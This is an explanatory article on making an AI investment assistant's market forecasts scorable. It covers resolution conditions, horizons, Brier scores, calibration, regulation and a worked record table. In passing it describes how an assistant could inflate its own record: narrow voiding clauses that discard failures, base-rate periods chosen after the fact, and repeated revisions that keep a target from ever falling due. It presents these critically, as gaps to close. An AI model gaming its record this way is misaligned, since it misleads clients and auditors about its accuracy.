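# How an AI investment assistant should state conjectures so that its advice can be scored later

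## What does it mean to score investment advice?

An AI investment assistant is a program, now usually a large language model, that answers questions about shares, funds and savings in ordinary language. Some are general chatbots that people ask about money, and others come from banks, brokers and advisers. Scoring an assistant's advice means recording what it said about the future and later comparing that with what happened, under rules strict enough that two people would arrive at the same number. Much of what assistants say about markets can't be scored this way because of how it is stated.

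A typical sentence such as "Bank shares look set to do well in the coming months" can't be scored, because no later price could contradict it. Suppose a client reads it in December, and by the end of March an index of UK bank shares has fallen 4%. If the whole market fell 9% over the same period, banks did well by comparison. If banks fell further than the market, "the coming months" might still include May, and a rise then would count. If they don't rise in May either, "bank shares" might have meant American banks, or only the largest ones. Even if all these readings fail, "look set to" only describes how things looked in December, and they may well have looked that way. The assistant's maker could also claim success after a rise of only 2%. A client therefore couldn't learn from a thousand such sentences whether the assistant can predict markets.

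### Facts, conjectures and recommendations

The sentence about bank shares usually appears with others. If a user asks whether to buy bank shares, an assistant might answer (the figures are invented): "UK bank shares have risen 18% this year. They look set to do well in the coming months. As you won't need this money for twenty years, you could move a tenth of it into a bank fund."

The rise of 18% is a factual claim. Errors in such claims matter, but anyone with a price series can check for them on the day, and later events don't change the result. "They look set to do well" is a conjecture, a claim about a future market outcome that may turn out false. The proposal to move a tenth of the money is a recommendation, a suggestion that a client buy, sell, hold or allocate. A recommendation may rest on conjectures, but it is not itself true or false, so it is judged by whether it fits the client.

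That is why later events can score only the conjecture directly. Suppose an assistant tells a retired client, who needs her savings for a house next year, to put them all into one bank's shares, and the shares rise 30%. The recommendation was still bad, because a fall of the same size would have cost her the house. Suppose it tells a saver with twenty years ahead of him to buy a broad spread of funds, and they lose 8% in the first year. The loss does not show that he should have done something else. Whether a recommendation was good depends on what the client needed and could afford to lose at the time. This standard is called suitability, and regulated advisers are legally required to meet it.

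Clients' returns are an imperfect score for an assistant's advice because they mix its view of the market with the amount of risk it proposed and with each client's decision to follow the proposal, delay it or ignore it. A high return in a rising market may reflect only large bets. Still, clients care about money, and comparing their returns has some value over many clients and many years.

An experiment by the wealth manager Elm Wealth found good judgement about market direction alongside bad judgement about the size of bets. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) reports that the researchers gave four language models old *Wall Street Journal* front pages carrying market-moving news, withheld what the markets did next, and let the models trade. Claude beat human players in 76% of roughly 200 sessions and ChatGPT in 63%, and both were relatively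 strong at predicting which way the market would go. The models' average positions in stocks ranged from 7 to 12 times their capital. At 12 times, a fall of a little over 8% wipes out everything, and the US stock market has moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000. Because the front pages were historical, the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, which would inflate the results on direction but not justify the size of the bets. Scoring only the models' conjectures would have given Claude good marks and missed the risk that its position sizes posed to a client.

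A score for conjectures covers only part of the advice, and suitability needs other tests. The score is still useful because a recommendation that rests on conjectures loses its support if they keep failing. An assistant can avoid scoring altogether by giving facts and recommendations and leaving out the conjecture. For example, "You could move a tenth of it into a bank fund" makes little sense unless bank shares will do at least as well, for this client's purposes, as whatever the money is in now. Nobody can score that conjecture until the assistant states it.

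### From a loose sentence to a number

The sentence about bank shares could instead read, "There is a 70% probability that the FTSE 350 Banks index will close higher on 30 June 2027 than it did on 4 December 2026, based on the index provider's published closing values."

The rewritten conjecture has a horizon, the exact date and time at which someone is to judge it, which is the close of trading in London on 30 June 2027. It also has a resolution condition, the written test, with its data source, that decides whether a conjecture came true. Here the test compares two published numbers. The new version is narrower and may disappoint a client who wanted to know whether banks are a good buy, but a stranger could score it on 1 July.

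Whether 70% is a bold forecast depends on the base rate, which is how often similar outcomes have happened in the past. Suppose the index rose in 62 of 100 earlier periods of about the same length. Somebody who knew nothing about banks could then reasonably forecast 62%. By saying 70%, the assistant claims to know something that raises the probability by eight percentage points. A client who hasn't heard the base rate may attribute the whole 70% to the assistant's insight.

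Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the conjectures to which an assistant gives 70%, about 70% should come true. Calibration can only be judged over a collection of conjectures. If an assistant gives a 70% chance that the bank index will rise and the index falls, the fall does not refute the 70%, because about three in ten conjectures at that level should fail. But if only four in ten come true over a long enough run, the assistant is poorly calibrated, and it cannot explain the failures away by reinterpreting its words. Good calibration is not the same as knowledge, because a forecaster who always repeats the base rate will be well calibrated as long as the future resembles the past, but will tell the client only what a table of old prices could.

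The Brier score puts a number on each result. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of conjectures, pᵢ is the probability stated for conjecture i, and oᵢ is 1 if it came true and 0 if it did not. For a conjecture at 70%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- if it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

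The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the conjecture comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who says 50% every time always gets 0.25. Ten conjectures at 70%, of which seven come true, score (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. If only six come true, the score is 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. Because the gap is squared, a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. "Look set to do well" can't be scored this way because it gives neither a probability nor an outcome that can be checked.

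### Who gives such advice now

In Britain, the answer depends on whether the assistant falls under the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, the FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but a tool that someone sets up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit.

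The reason is how the law draws the boundary of regulation, known as the perimeter. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) explains that a firm needs the FCA's authorisation if it carries out a specified activity, for a specified kind of product, by way of business, whatever technology it uses. Regulated advice is a personal recommendation based on the client's individual circumstances, whereas guidance gives information or narrows the options without making such a recommendation. On this description, a conjecture about bank shares that recommends nothing and is addressed to nobody in particular is closer to guidance.

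Many chatbot users, however, ask for more than conjectures. *AI Consumer Research*, a survey that the research company Yonder carried out for the FCA in April 2026, covered 5,026 people with a day-to-day bank account, a group that includes nearly all adults. It found that 16% use AI for at least one task in their personal finances. Among these users, 72% have it summarise or explain things, and 61% ask it to suggest what they should do, based on information they provide, which is close to asking for a recommendation.

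For its smaller survey, on 24 July 2026, the FCA questioned the people most likely to use AI for investing: 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. Of the whole sample, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. Two-thirds expected to rely on AI more over the following year.

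The FCA reports that 44% of the younger investors wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from the official schemes if AI advice went wrong. It also found that 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based solely on what an AI produced. That last figure measures an attitude, and the larger survey suggests that people are more cautious in practice. Among people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product, between 14% and 25%, depending on the product, followed its suggestion, and most compared it with other sources. Most of the younger investors (73%) also knew that AI can give wrong information.

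Using AI for personal finance does not seem to clear up confusion about protection. Yonder/FCA asked what a person could do if something went wrong after taking advice about investment options from a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Only 40% of all consumers knew that there was no formal route, and 21% chose at least one route that does not exist, compared with 41% of people who already used AI for their finances.

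The FCA warns these investors that AI "cannot predict how your investment will perform", which is prudent advice for a beginner. But assistants make predictions anyway, and we could learn whether they are any better than the base rate only by scoring them.

#### The boundary under review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could transform retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published on 6 July 2026, makes seven priority recommendations, the first of which is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter". Mills found the overall framework sound but under strain where chatbots make personalised suggestions. Only about 9% of consumers take traditional regulated advice, so a chatbot that knows a person's circumstances could reach many people who now get none. It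 could also give them something that resembles regulated advice without the duties that come with it. Regulated firms complained to Mills that the rules restrict them from offering similar personal support.

Mills proposed that the FCA review, within three to six months, general-purpose models outside its regulatory perimeter, including how the line between advice and guidance works in a conversation. The FCA would then decide whether to amend its own guidance, recommend that the government move the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

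Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, set out the regulator's position in a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). She said the FCA was taking six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). She also asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" but set no deadline. Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out pressing for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

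Gareth Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's view that chatbot users receive no regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny". This dispute has limited bearing on scoring. A disclaimer may correct the mistaken belief in a safety net, which would help the 44%. But because the same disclaimer accompanies every answer, it doesn't help a client tell an assistant whose conjectures usually come true from one whose conjectures don't.

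Firms inside the perimeter must follow rules on suitability and on what they may say about future performance, and they remain responsible when they use AI. EconoTimes notes that the FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published on the day of Rusu's speech, add no new requirements, and that firms remain answerable for AI services they buy from others. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the regulator reminded firms using agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

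Some transactions now involve both kinds of assistant. In August 2026 Scalable Capital, a Munich bank with more than a million customers, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other assistants. Hong reports that a customer can ask the chatbot to analyse a portfolio, watch for shares that have fallen several months in a row, and prepare an order. The customer must approve each trade, and the bank then executes it on its own regulated systems. The bank will have a record of the order, but the conjecture that prompted it may exist only in the customer's chat history with another company.

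## What must a market conjecture specify so that a stranger can mark it right or wrong?

The scorable version of the sentence about bank shares named an index, two dates and a source of prices, but it left open questions such as whether dividends count and what happens if the provider stops publishing the index. The assistant has to settle these questions in writing beforehand, because once the horizon has passed, everybody knows which answer would favour the assistant.

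Decision analysts check wording by imagining a clairvoyant, whom McNamee and Celona (2008) describe in *Decision Analysis for the Professional* as able to answer any question accurately, even about the future, but without expertise or analytical skill. The wording passes if the clairvoyant can state the outcome without first asking a question. Their example, a company's production costs in 2010, fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether to use today's dollars or those of 2010, and whether to include depreciation, fixed costs and allocated expenses. Ronald Howard had set out this "clarity test" in 1988 in *Decision Analysis*, which says it "makes sure we know what we are talking about".

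McNamee and Celona warn that the test is "surprisingly difficult to pass", and a later study supports them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had language models write questions about future events and had other models reject any that were dull, ambiguous or hard to resolve. Of 14,073 questions, 1,499 remained after this filter and the removal of duplicates. Expert forecasters then read 149 of the remaining questions and still rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

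### What the conjecture measures

A company's name often doesn't identify the exact security. Good Judgment Open's *Will Berkshire Hathaway (Berkshire) announce a stock split before 10 November 2026?* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, gives the closing prices on 12 December 2025 as $748,886.97 for Berkshire's Class A shares and $499.52 for its Class B shares. "Berkshire will close above $500 next week" was nearly certain for Class A but had close to a 50% chance for Class B. Funds also come in several classes, some of which pay out dividends while others reinvest them. An ISIN, the international code for a security, separates the classes, but one security can trade on several exchanges, so the record needs the exchange too. *DelistBench* (2026), a test of how well language models find announcements that a share is leaving an exchange, judges each case for one exact listing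 and venue.

A conjecture must also state whether returns include dividends. A price return counts only the change in price, whereas a total return adds dividends. A bank share that starts at €100, pays a dividend of €4 and ends at €98 has lost 2% on price and gained 2% in total. A conjecture that compares a share with a benchmark must use the same measure for both. When dividend data for the benchmark are missing, *When Alpha Breaks* (2026), a study of models that rank shares, subtracts the benchmark's price return from the share's total return and logs that it has done so. If the benchmark pays 1.5% a year in dividends, this overstates every share's return relative to the benchmark by 1.5 percentage points over a year.

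The choice of currency can also reverse a result. If a US bank fund rises 5% in dollars while the dollar falls 7% against the euro, an investor in Paris loses about 2% in euros (1.05 × 0.93 ≈ 0.977). *FAR-Trans* (2024), a dataset for testing systems that recommend investments, drew on price series that switched currency partway through and converted them all to euros. A program that missed such a switch would treat it as a sudden rise or fall in price.

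### Where the measurement starts and ends

An analyst who says that a share "still has 10% to go" may be measuring from today's price or from the price on the day of the original forecast. *When Is Fresh AI Stock Analysis Worth It?* (Ramdowar, 2026), a paper by the maker of an AI stock-research product, gives an example. Suppose an old report started at a price of 100 and predicted 105 by today and 120 by the horizon, but the share is already at 110. If the target is still 120, the predicted gain from today's price is 120/110 − 1, or 9.09%. If the report's predicted growth rate for the remaining period still holds, the gain is 120/105 − 1, or 14.29%, and the target rises to 125.71. A record therefore needs the starting price or a rule for finding it.

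"Yesterday's close" is slightly ambiguous as a reference price. *Trading Before a Committed Rebalance* (2026) distinguishes the daily close from the last five-minute price of the regular session. Using the daily close changed the sign of the return up to noon in 13 of 1,972 cases, or 17 when cash distributions were counted. That is less than 1%, so the choice wouldn't matter for most conjectures, but it can matter for near-ties, which people are most likely to argue about. It also helps to start from a price that nobody knows yet. In Ramdowar's tests, the scoring period starts at the first saved close after the last report in a batch, so no forecast can get credit for an earlier price move.

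A conjecture must also state its horizon, the date on which it will be scored. Ramdowar built portfolios of ten shares from old AI price targets and compared them with SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The portfolio bought on 7 May 2026 was ahead of SPY on 30 July, but by 30 October it had lost 11.26% while SPY had gained 3.46%. Without a date, "This portfolio will beat SPY" could be marked right in July or wrong in October. The conjecture also needs a rule for which price to use if the exchange is shut on the due date. Ramdowar takes the last close on or before that date.

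An assistant can forecast an index for several specific dates rather than one. Schwab Asset Management's *Time of the Season … For Year-End Targets* objects that a year-end target rests on a single calendar day and ignores the path that investors experience on the way. That makes the target less useful, but a vaguer date would make it harder to score. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated test of forecasting by language models, asks for up to eight forecasts on the same question, with dates from seven days to ten years ahead.

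### Price targets and the missing words "at the end"

A price target is an analyst's forecast of a security's price, usually twelve months ahead. It specifies the security, the price and the date, but usually not whether the security must be at the target price on that date or only reach it at some time before. Bradshaw, Brown and Huang (2013), in *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?*, found that 38% of twelve-month targets from 2000 to 2009 were met at the end of the twelve months, and 64% were met at some time during them.

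A target price can reasonably be read as a prediction for some time within the period or for its end. *Target Price Accuracy in Equity Research* (Bonini, Zanetti and colleagues, 2010) argues that people generally read it the first way. That reading suits an investor who sells as soon as the share reaches the target, but an investor who holds for the full year gets the price at the end.

Much of the gap between 38% and 64% would appear even if analysts knew nothing. If a price wanders without any trend, then once it has touched a target above its starting point, it is as likely to finish above the target as below it. About half of the targets it touches will therefore also be met at the end, so the "at some time" rate will be about twice the end rate. In the figures from Bradshaw and colleagues, 59% of the targets touched were also met at the end (38 out of every 64). An analyst can therefore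 get a much higher hit rate by counting targets met at any time.

Failing to specify whether a target must be met at some time during the year or at its end has confused researchers too. *The Structure of Financial Equity Research Reports* (2024) contrasts one study, in which 54% of targets "are achieved within a year", with another in which only 38% "are met within a one-year horizon". The 38% matches the end-of-year figure from Bradshaw and colleagues, whose figure for "at some time" is 64%, higher than the first study's 54%. Researchers also disagree about what the 54%, from a 2005 study by Asquith and colleagues, measures. Bonini and colleagues describe that study as checking prices at the end of the period, whereas *The Structure of Financial Equity Research Reports* describes it as counting targets achieved within the year.

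The Australian website Market Index (2026) used another definition, counting a target as successful only if the share price ended within about 10% of it. It compared analysts' average targets for 217 Australian shares, set on 8 April 2025, with prices on 16 April 2026, and 19.4% succeeded. Another 28.1% of the shares finished more than 10% above their targets. These counted as misses, but they would be hits under a test that only required the price to reach the target.

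FactSet (2025), a financial data company, reports the size of analysts' errors instead of a hit rate. From 2005 to 2024, analysts' targets at the start of each year implied an S&P 500 level that was on average about 5.9% too high. For 2025 the implied level was 2.5% too low, but FactSet calculated that figure before the year had ended, so the size of the error depended on the date chosen.

### The threshold

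Whether a portfolio did "well" depends on what it is compared with. In the runs where Ramdowar kept the same language model throughout, the portfolios built from old targets gained 2.25% on average over three months, which was better than SPY's 1.66% but worse than the 4.24% for portfolios built from fresh AI reports.

The most useful threshold is usually the return on whatever the client holds now, such as a savings account or a broad share fund. The assistant should also record how to score a tie, since "higher than" and "at least as high as" give different results when two rounded figures match.

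### Data, splits and companies that disappear

Two people can download the same share's price history and get different numbers. *Interpretable Allocation and Model-Predictive Rebalancing of Equity Portfolios* (2026) uses three price files from one vendor, which adjusted each file for share splits up to the date it created the file. When a share split between two of those dates, joining the files produced a false one-day jump in its price. The record should therefore name the data source and the date on which to retrieve the figures.

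A conjecture also can't be scored if its source doesn't provide the data. An expert checked 100 of the questions from Bosse and colleagues and found three that nobody could resolve for this reason. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the required figures. Naming a backup source would help in many such cases, and checking beforehand that the source publishes the figure would have caught two of the three.

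Splits need a rule because they change the price of a share without changing the value of the client's holding. In a 2-for-1 split, each share at €100 becomes two shares at €50. If the new shares then close at €51, the client has gained 2%, but a program that compares 51 with 100 will report a loss of 49%. The usual fix, which *FAR-Trans* applies, is to halve all the prices from before the split. Official data may not include this kind of adjustment. *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets* (2026) reports that the "previous close" published by NSE, a large Indian exchange, is not adjusted for bonus issues, in which a company gives its shareholders extra shares for free.

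Researchers often exclude awkward cases. Bonini and colleagues left out delisted companies, along with 194 reports on companies that split or bought back their shares before the target date. Ramdowar dropped three listings that were sensitive to splits. *When Alpha Breaks* excludes shares that delist without a final price. This keeps a study's data clean, but an assistant's record has to include such cases, because a client whose share goes bankrupt still loses the money. Suppose an assistant says of 100 shares that each will rise, and 60 rise, 35 fall and 5 go bankrupt. Leaving out the bankrupt companies raises its success rate from 60% to 63%, and the increase is largest for assistants that pick the riskiest companies. A better rule adjusts for splits and settles a delisted share at its final price and an acquired company at the price its shareholders received.

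Some conjectures still have to be void, counting neither for nor against the assistant. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions needed annulling, compared with about 8% historically at Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. The conditions for voiding a conjecture should be narrow and concern the measurement, such as "both data sources have stopped publishing". A clause such as "void in exceptional market conditions" would let an assistant discard its failures, since forecasts fail most often when markets do something exceptional. Writers can sometimes avoid a void by saying which details don't matter. In the Berkshire question, the first announcement of a split counts and the date it takes effect is "immaterial", so a delay can't lead to a dispute.

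### Probability, interval and information cut-off

These fields all describe the event, but the record also needs the assistant's judgement of it and the information behind that judgement. *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) provides an output format for this. For each share, a model must give the probability that the return will be positive and an 80% prediction interval, a range that should have an 80% chance of containing the return. It may add a written explanation, which doesn't affect the score.

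The probability must be a number, because people attach very different percentages to words like "likely". It applies to a yes-or-no question, so the client also needs an interval to see how large the gain or loss might be. The interval needs a stated percentage, because a range that should contain the outcome half the time is much narrower than one that should contain it nine times in ten. The assistant should also state how the remaining probability is split, normally 10% below an 80% interval and 10% above.

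The record should also include the formula for the return. FinBench uses the log return, r = ln(P_target / P_ref), where P_ref is the price at the time of the forecast and P_target is the later price. For small moves this is close to the ordinary percentage change (a 5% rise gives 0.049), but a fall that a client would call 50% has a log return of −0.69.

FinBench also applies what Ghosh and Devarakonda call time-gating. A model that forecasts at 09:30 New York time receives only prices and news with timestamps up to 09:30, and the price just before 15:55 decides the result. This keeps the model from seeing data such as the day's highest price, which nobody knows until the day is over. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable forecasting tests, also gives the model a forecast date and tells it to treat that date as today. This instruction is weaker than withholding the data, because a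 model can't reliably ignore what it has already learned.

For a live assistant, the information cut-off determines whether it already knew the answer. This cut-off can differ from the time of the forecast. Bosse and colleagues gathered their research in late October 2025 and reused it for models that produced their probabilities later. Recording only the later time would make those models appear to have seen more recent news than they had.

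Even a clairvoyant would have to ask which price to use when scoring a conjecture in FinBench's format. It defines the "mid-price" as the average of a high and a low but doesn't say over what period, and traders usually use that term for the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell.

The accompanying pilot is too small to prove anything about the models. It contains 33 forecasts for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, all from 15 January 2025. The models forecast at three times of day, and every forecast ended at 15:55, so they cover at most nine price moves, which overlap. Ghosh and Devarakonda call the pilot a sanity check. Their reported figure of 0.83 also can't be right as labelled. They give it as the share of outcomes that fell within the 80% intervals of several models, based on three forecasts each, but three forecasts can only produce shares of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. They report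 the same 0.83 for GPT-4o from nine forecasts, where the nearest possible shares are 0.78 and 0.89.

### Revisions

Forecasters often revise their forecasts, as they should when the news changes. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) covers 41,640 analyst reports that gave a price target for a share with an earlier target. The new target was higher in 22.6% of them and lower in 14.8%, and the median gap since the earlier target was 27 days. At that pace, analysts would issue about a dozen newer targets before a twelve-month target fell due. If they renew the target every month, its due date stays twelve months away, so it never gets checked. Schwab Asset Management similarly complains that strategists routinely revise their year-end S&P 500 targets "to chase the market rather than anticipate it".

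When an assistant revises a forecast, it should leave the original entry unchanged and add the revision as a separate entry, with its own time, cut-off and probability and a pointer to the original. Both entries then get a score. The times matter because a later forecast is easier to get right. Suppose an assistant in December gives a bank fund a 57% chance of beating another fund by June, then raises this to 90% in late May, when the bank fund is far ahead. The second forecast will probably score well but shows little foresight. Without the original entry, a reader would see only the 90% forecast.

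### The bank-shares sentence, rewritten

Suppose the client who asked about bank shares has the money in a broad European share fund. The client then needs to know whether a bank fund is likely to return more than that one. With invented funds and figures, the assistant could say:

"I think there is a 57% chance that fund A, the bank fund, will return more than fund B, your current fund, between the close of trading on 7 December 2026 and the close on 7 June 2027. Both returns are in euros and include dividends. There is an 80% chance that fund A's return will be between 9 percentage points below fund B's and 12 points above it."

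The record behind this answer contains the details that would clutter the conversation:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruments | Fund A (European bank shares) and fund B (broad European shares), each with its ISIN, as traded on Xetra in Frankfurt |
| Return | Total return in per cent, with dividends before tax reinvested at the close on the day the fund first trades without them |
| Currency | Euro |
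| Starting price | Closing-auction price on 7 December 2026 |
| Horizon | Closing auction on 7 June 2027; if there is none, the last one before it |
| Threshold | Return of A minus return of B is greater than zero; a tie counts as false |
| Data source | The exchange's closing prices and the fund managers' dividend notices, as published on 14 June 2027; backup: a named data vendor |
| Probability | 57% |
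| Base rate | 52%: A returned more in 52 of 100 earlier six-month periods |
| Prediction interval | 80% for the difference in returns: −9 to +12 percentage points, with 10% on each side |
| Information cut-off | 7 December 2026, 12:00 Frankfurt time |
| Time of issue | 7 December 2026, 12:15 Frankfurt time |
| Splits, mergers, closures | Adjust for splits; value a fund that merges or closes at its final price or payout, held as cash until the horizon |
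| Void if | Either fund has no closing price on 7 December 2026, or neither data source covers both funds at the horizon |
| Revisions | None; any later entry gets its own number and points to this one |

Suppose fund A starts at €40.00, pays a dividend of €0.80 when its price is €40.00, and ends at €41.80. Reinvesting the dividend turns each share into 1.02 shares, so the total return is 41.80 × 1.02 / 40.00 − 1, or 6.6%. Fund B pays no dividend and rises from €100 to €106, a return of 6.0%. The stranger marks the conjecture true, and the difference of 0.6 percentage points lies inside the interval. On price alone, fund A would have gained 4.5% and the conjecture would have failed, so the result here depends on the entry about dividends.

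The probability and the interval should also agree, which the stranger can check on the first day. The middle of the range from −9 to +12 is +1.5, and each end is 10.5 points away. If the possible differences follow a normal distribution, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so one standard deviation is 10.5 / 1.28, or 8.2 points. Zero is then 1.5 / 8.2 = 0.18 standard deviations below the middle, and the chance of a result above zero is 57%. Returns do not follow this distribution exactly, so small mismatches are harmless. But if the assistant had given the same interval with a probability of 75%, it would have to explain the mismatch.

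### "If rates are cut"

Assistants often attach a condition to a forecast, as in "If rates are cut, banks should lag the market." The clairvoyant would have to ask which central bank, which rate and by what date, so the "if" clause needs its own resolution condition. In the bank-fund example, it might be that by 31 March 2027 the European Central Bank announces a deposit rate below the one in force on 7 December 2026. The assistant must also record whether the six months for comparing the funds begin on 7 December or on the day of the cut.

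If the cut doesn't happen, the usual treatment is to void the conjecture. That leaves an easy way out, because an assistant can make bold claims about unlikely conditions and almost never get a score. Asking for the probability of the condition as well closes this gap. ForecastBench goes further by pairing questions and asking for a probability for every combination of outcomes. For a rate cut and the two funds, the answers might be:

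| | Fund A returns more | Fund A does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cut by 31 March | 26% | 14% | 40% |
| No rate cut | 31% | 29% | 60% |
| Total | 57% | 43% | 100% |

The probability that fund A returns more if there is a cut is 26/40, or 65%. Without a cut it is 31/60, or about 52%. Exactly one of the four combinations comes true, so an auditor can always score the forecast. However, the assistant has to produce four consistent numbers, and a client would probably want to see only the 65%.

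The 65% describes how bank shares would do in a world where the cut happens, including everything that led to it. Central banks often cut rates because the economy is weakening, so the figure doesn't mean that a cut would help banks. A client who reads it as cause and effect may draw the wrong conclusion even if the forecast is well calibrated.

### "I have no view beyond the base rate"

Often the assistant knows nothing useful about which fund will do better. It can then say, "I have no view on this. In the past, fund A has returned more in 52% of six-month periods." This is also a conjecture, with a probability of 52%, and the assistant should record it with the same fields as any other, plus a mark showing that it claimed no special knowledge.

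Without "no view" entries, an auditor sees only the questions on which the assistant was confident enough to give a view, and cannot tell an assistant that answered 20 out of 100 questions from one that received only 20. The entries also let the auditor check whether the assistant was right to hold back. It was right if events in those cases followed the base rate. If the probabilities it gave elsewhere for the same questions were much more accurate than the base rate, it was withholding useful information from clients.

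The base rate is a better forecast than the 50% that people sometimes use to express ignorance. For the bank index that rose in 62 of 100 earlier periods, always saying 62% would give a Brier score of 0.236 if the future resembled the past, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. ForecastBench enters 50% when a model fails to answer a question built from a dataset, such as one about share prices. An assistant that doesn't reply should instead get a separate mark, so that nobody mistakes a technical failure for a considered "no view".

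A base rate also depends on which past period it covers. One of FinBench's baselines is the share of recent days on which the price rose, for example over the last 60 days. After a strong quarter, this share can be far above the average of the last twenty years. An assistant could make its forecasts look better by choosing between the two after the fact, so it should record the period in advance.

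An assistant can tell a client it has "no view" on which fund will return more by June and still make a recommendation. It may suggest keeping only a tenth of the money in bank shares because a larger holding would lose too much if banks failed, and that reason holds whichever fund does better.

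## What do suitability and disclosure rules require an adviser to say about the future?

Under suitability law, whether a recommendation is acceptable depends largely on the client's circumstances, such as how large a loss the client can afford, and not on whether a forecast comes true. Other rules govern what firms say about the future in published research, advertising and messages to customers. Some of these rules require a time horizon, a statement of assumptions or a record of past forecasts, but none requires a probability or a score.

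### Suitability depends on what the adviser knew at the time

In the US, the rule that applies to a broker depends on the customer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, issued Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI), which covers recommendations to people investing for personal, family or household purposes, known as retail customers. Rule 2111, from the brokers' self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), covers recommendations to other customers, such as companies and pension funds. *Response to Comments* (Savage, 2026), a letter to the SEC on FINRA's behalf, confirms that Rule 2111 does not apply where Reg BI does.

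Reg BI requires a broker to act in the customer's best interest at the time it makes the recommendation. The broker must:

- understand the risks, rewards and costs of what it recommends, and have a reasonable basis to believe that it could be in the best interest of at least some retail customers
- have a reasonable basis to believe that it is in the best interest of this particular customer
- have a reasonable basis to believe that a series of recommended trades, taken together, is not excessive

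Rule 2111 has the same steps, with "suitable" as the standard. US law treats registered investment advisers separately from brokers. These advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which also requires advice in the client's best interest.

To apply these tests, a broker needs the customer's profile, which includes age, finances, experience, risk tolerance and "investment time horizon", which is how long the customer can leave the money invested. That horizon is unrelated to when a forecast should be checked, so a client with a twenty-year horizon can receive a conjecture to be checked in six months.

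Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU directive that governs investment firms, requires a firm to find out, before advising, what the client knows about investing, what losses they can bear, and what they want to achieve. Under Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which fills in the directive's details, the recommendation must meet the client's objectives, and the client must be able to bear the financial risk and have the knowledge to understand it. The firm must also give a retail client a written statement explaining why the advice is suitable. If an automated system produces the advice, the firm remains responsible for assessing suitability. British firms follow suitability rules in the FCA's handbook that derive from MiFID II.

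All these tests apply on the day of the advice. Suppose an assistant tells a client that fund A, the bank fund, has a 57% chance of returning more than fund B by June. The client has €50,000 in savings and must pay €48,000 in tax in June, but the assistant recommends putting all the savings into fund A. The fund gains 6.6% and beats fund B, so the conjecture was right. The recommendation was still unsuitable, because a 5% fall would have left the client unable to pay the tax.

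The second client has €200,000 in fund B, a secure income and no need for the money for fifteen years. The assistant recommends moving €20,000 into fund A, which then falls 15% while fund B stays level. The conjecture was wrong and the client has lost €3,000, or 1.5% of the total. The recommendation may still have been suitable, because this client could easily bear such a loss and the assistant had stated a 43% chance that fund A would do no better than fund B.

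If an assistant recommends fund A because it expects the fund to do better, the law requires the firm to have a reasonable basis for that expectation. A 57% probability made up on the spot isn't a reasonable basis, even if the fund does do better. A record of past conjectures could therefore matter in a dispute about suitability. If a firm knows that its assistant's forecasts about bank funds have failed for three years, it will find it harder to defend a recommendation that relies on the next one.

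Outcomes also affect which clients complain. The client who lost €3,000 is more likely to complain than the client with the tax bill, who made money. If that client complains, the firm has to show what it knew months earlier, and a dated record with an information cut-off is better evidence than an employee's memory.

### Ratings and price targets in the US

FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, the US rule on published research about shares, is more specific about forecasts. A firm that rates shares must define each rating in every report, including its time horizon and any benchmark. For example, "buy" might mean that the firm expects a share to return more than the S&P 500 over the next twelve months. The definition must also fit the ordinary meaning of the word, so a firm can't define "hold" to mean that it expects a share to lose a fifth of its value.

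The rule requires a time horizon for ratings but doesn't expressly require a date for price targets. For a price target, the firm must have a reasonable basis, explain its valuation method and present the risks that could prevent the share from reaching the target. It doesn't have to say whether it expects the share to reach the target at some point during the period or to be there at the end. Bradshaw and colleagues found that this choice greatly affects the hit rate.

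A firm that has rated a share or set price targets for it for at least a year must also publish a chart of the share's daily closing prices. The chart goes back three years, or to the start of coverage if that is more recent, and marks every date on which the firm set or changed a rating or target. Readers can use it to check whether the price ever reached a target.

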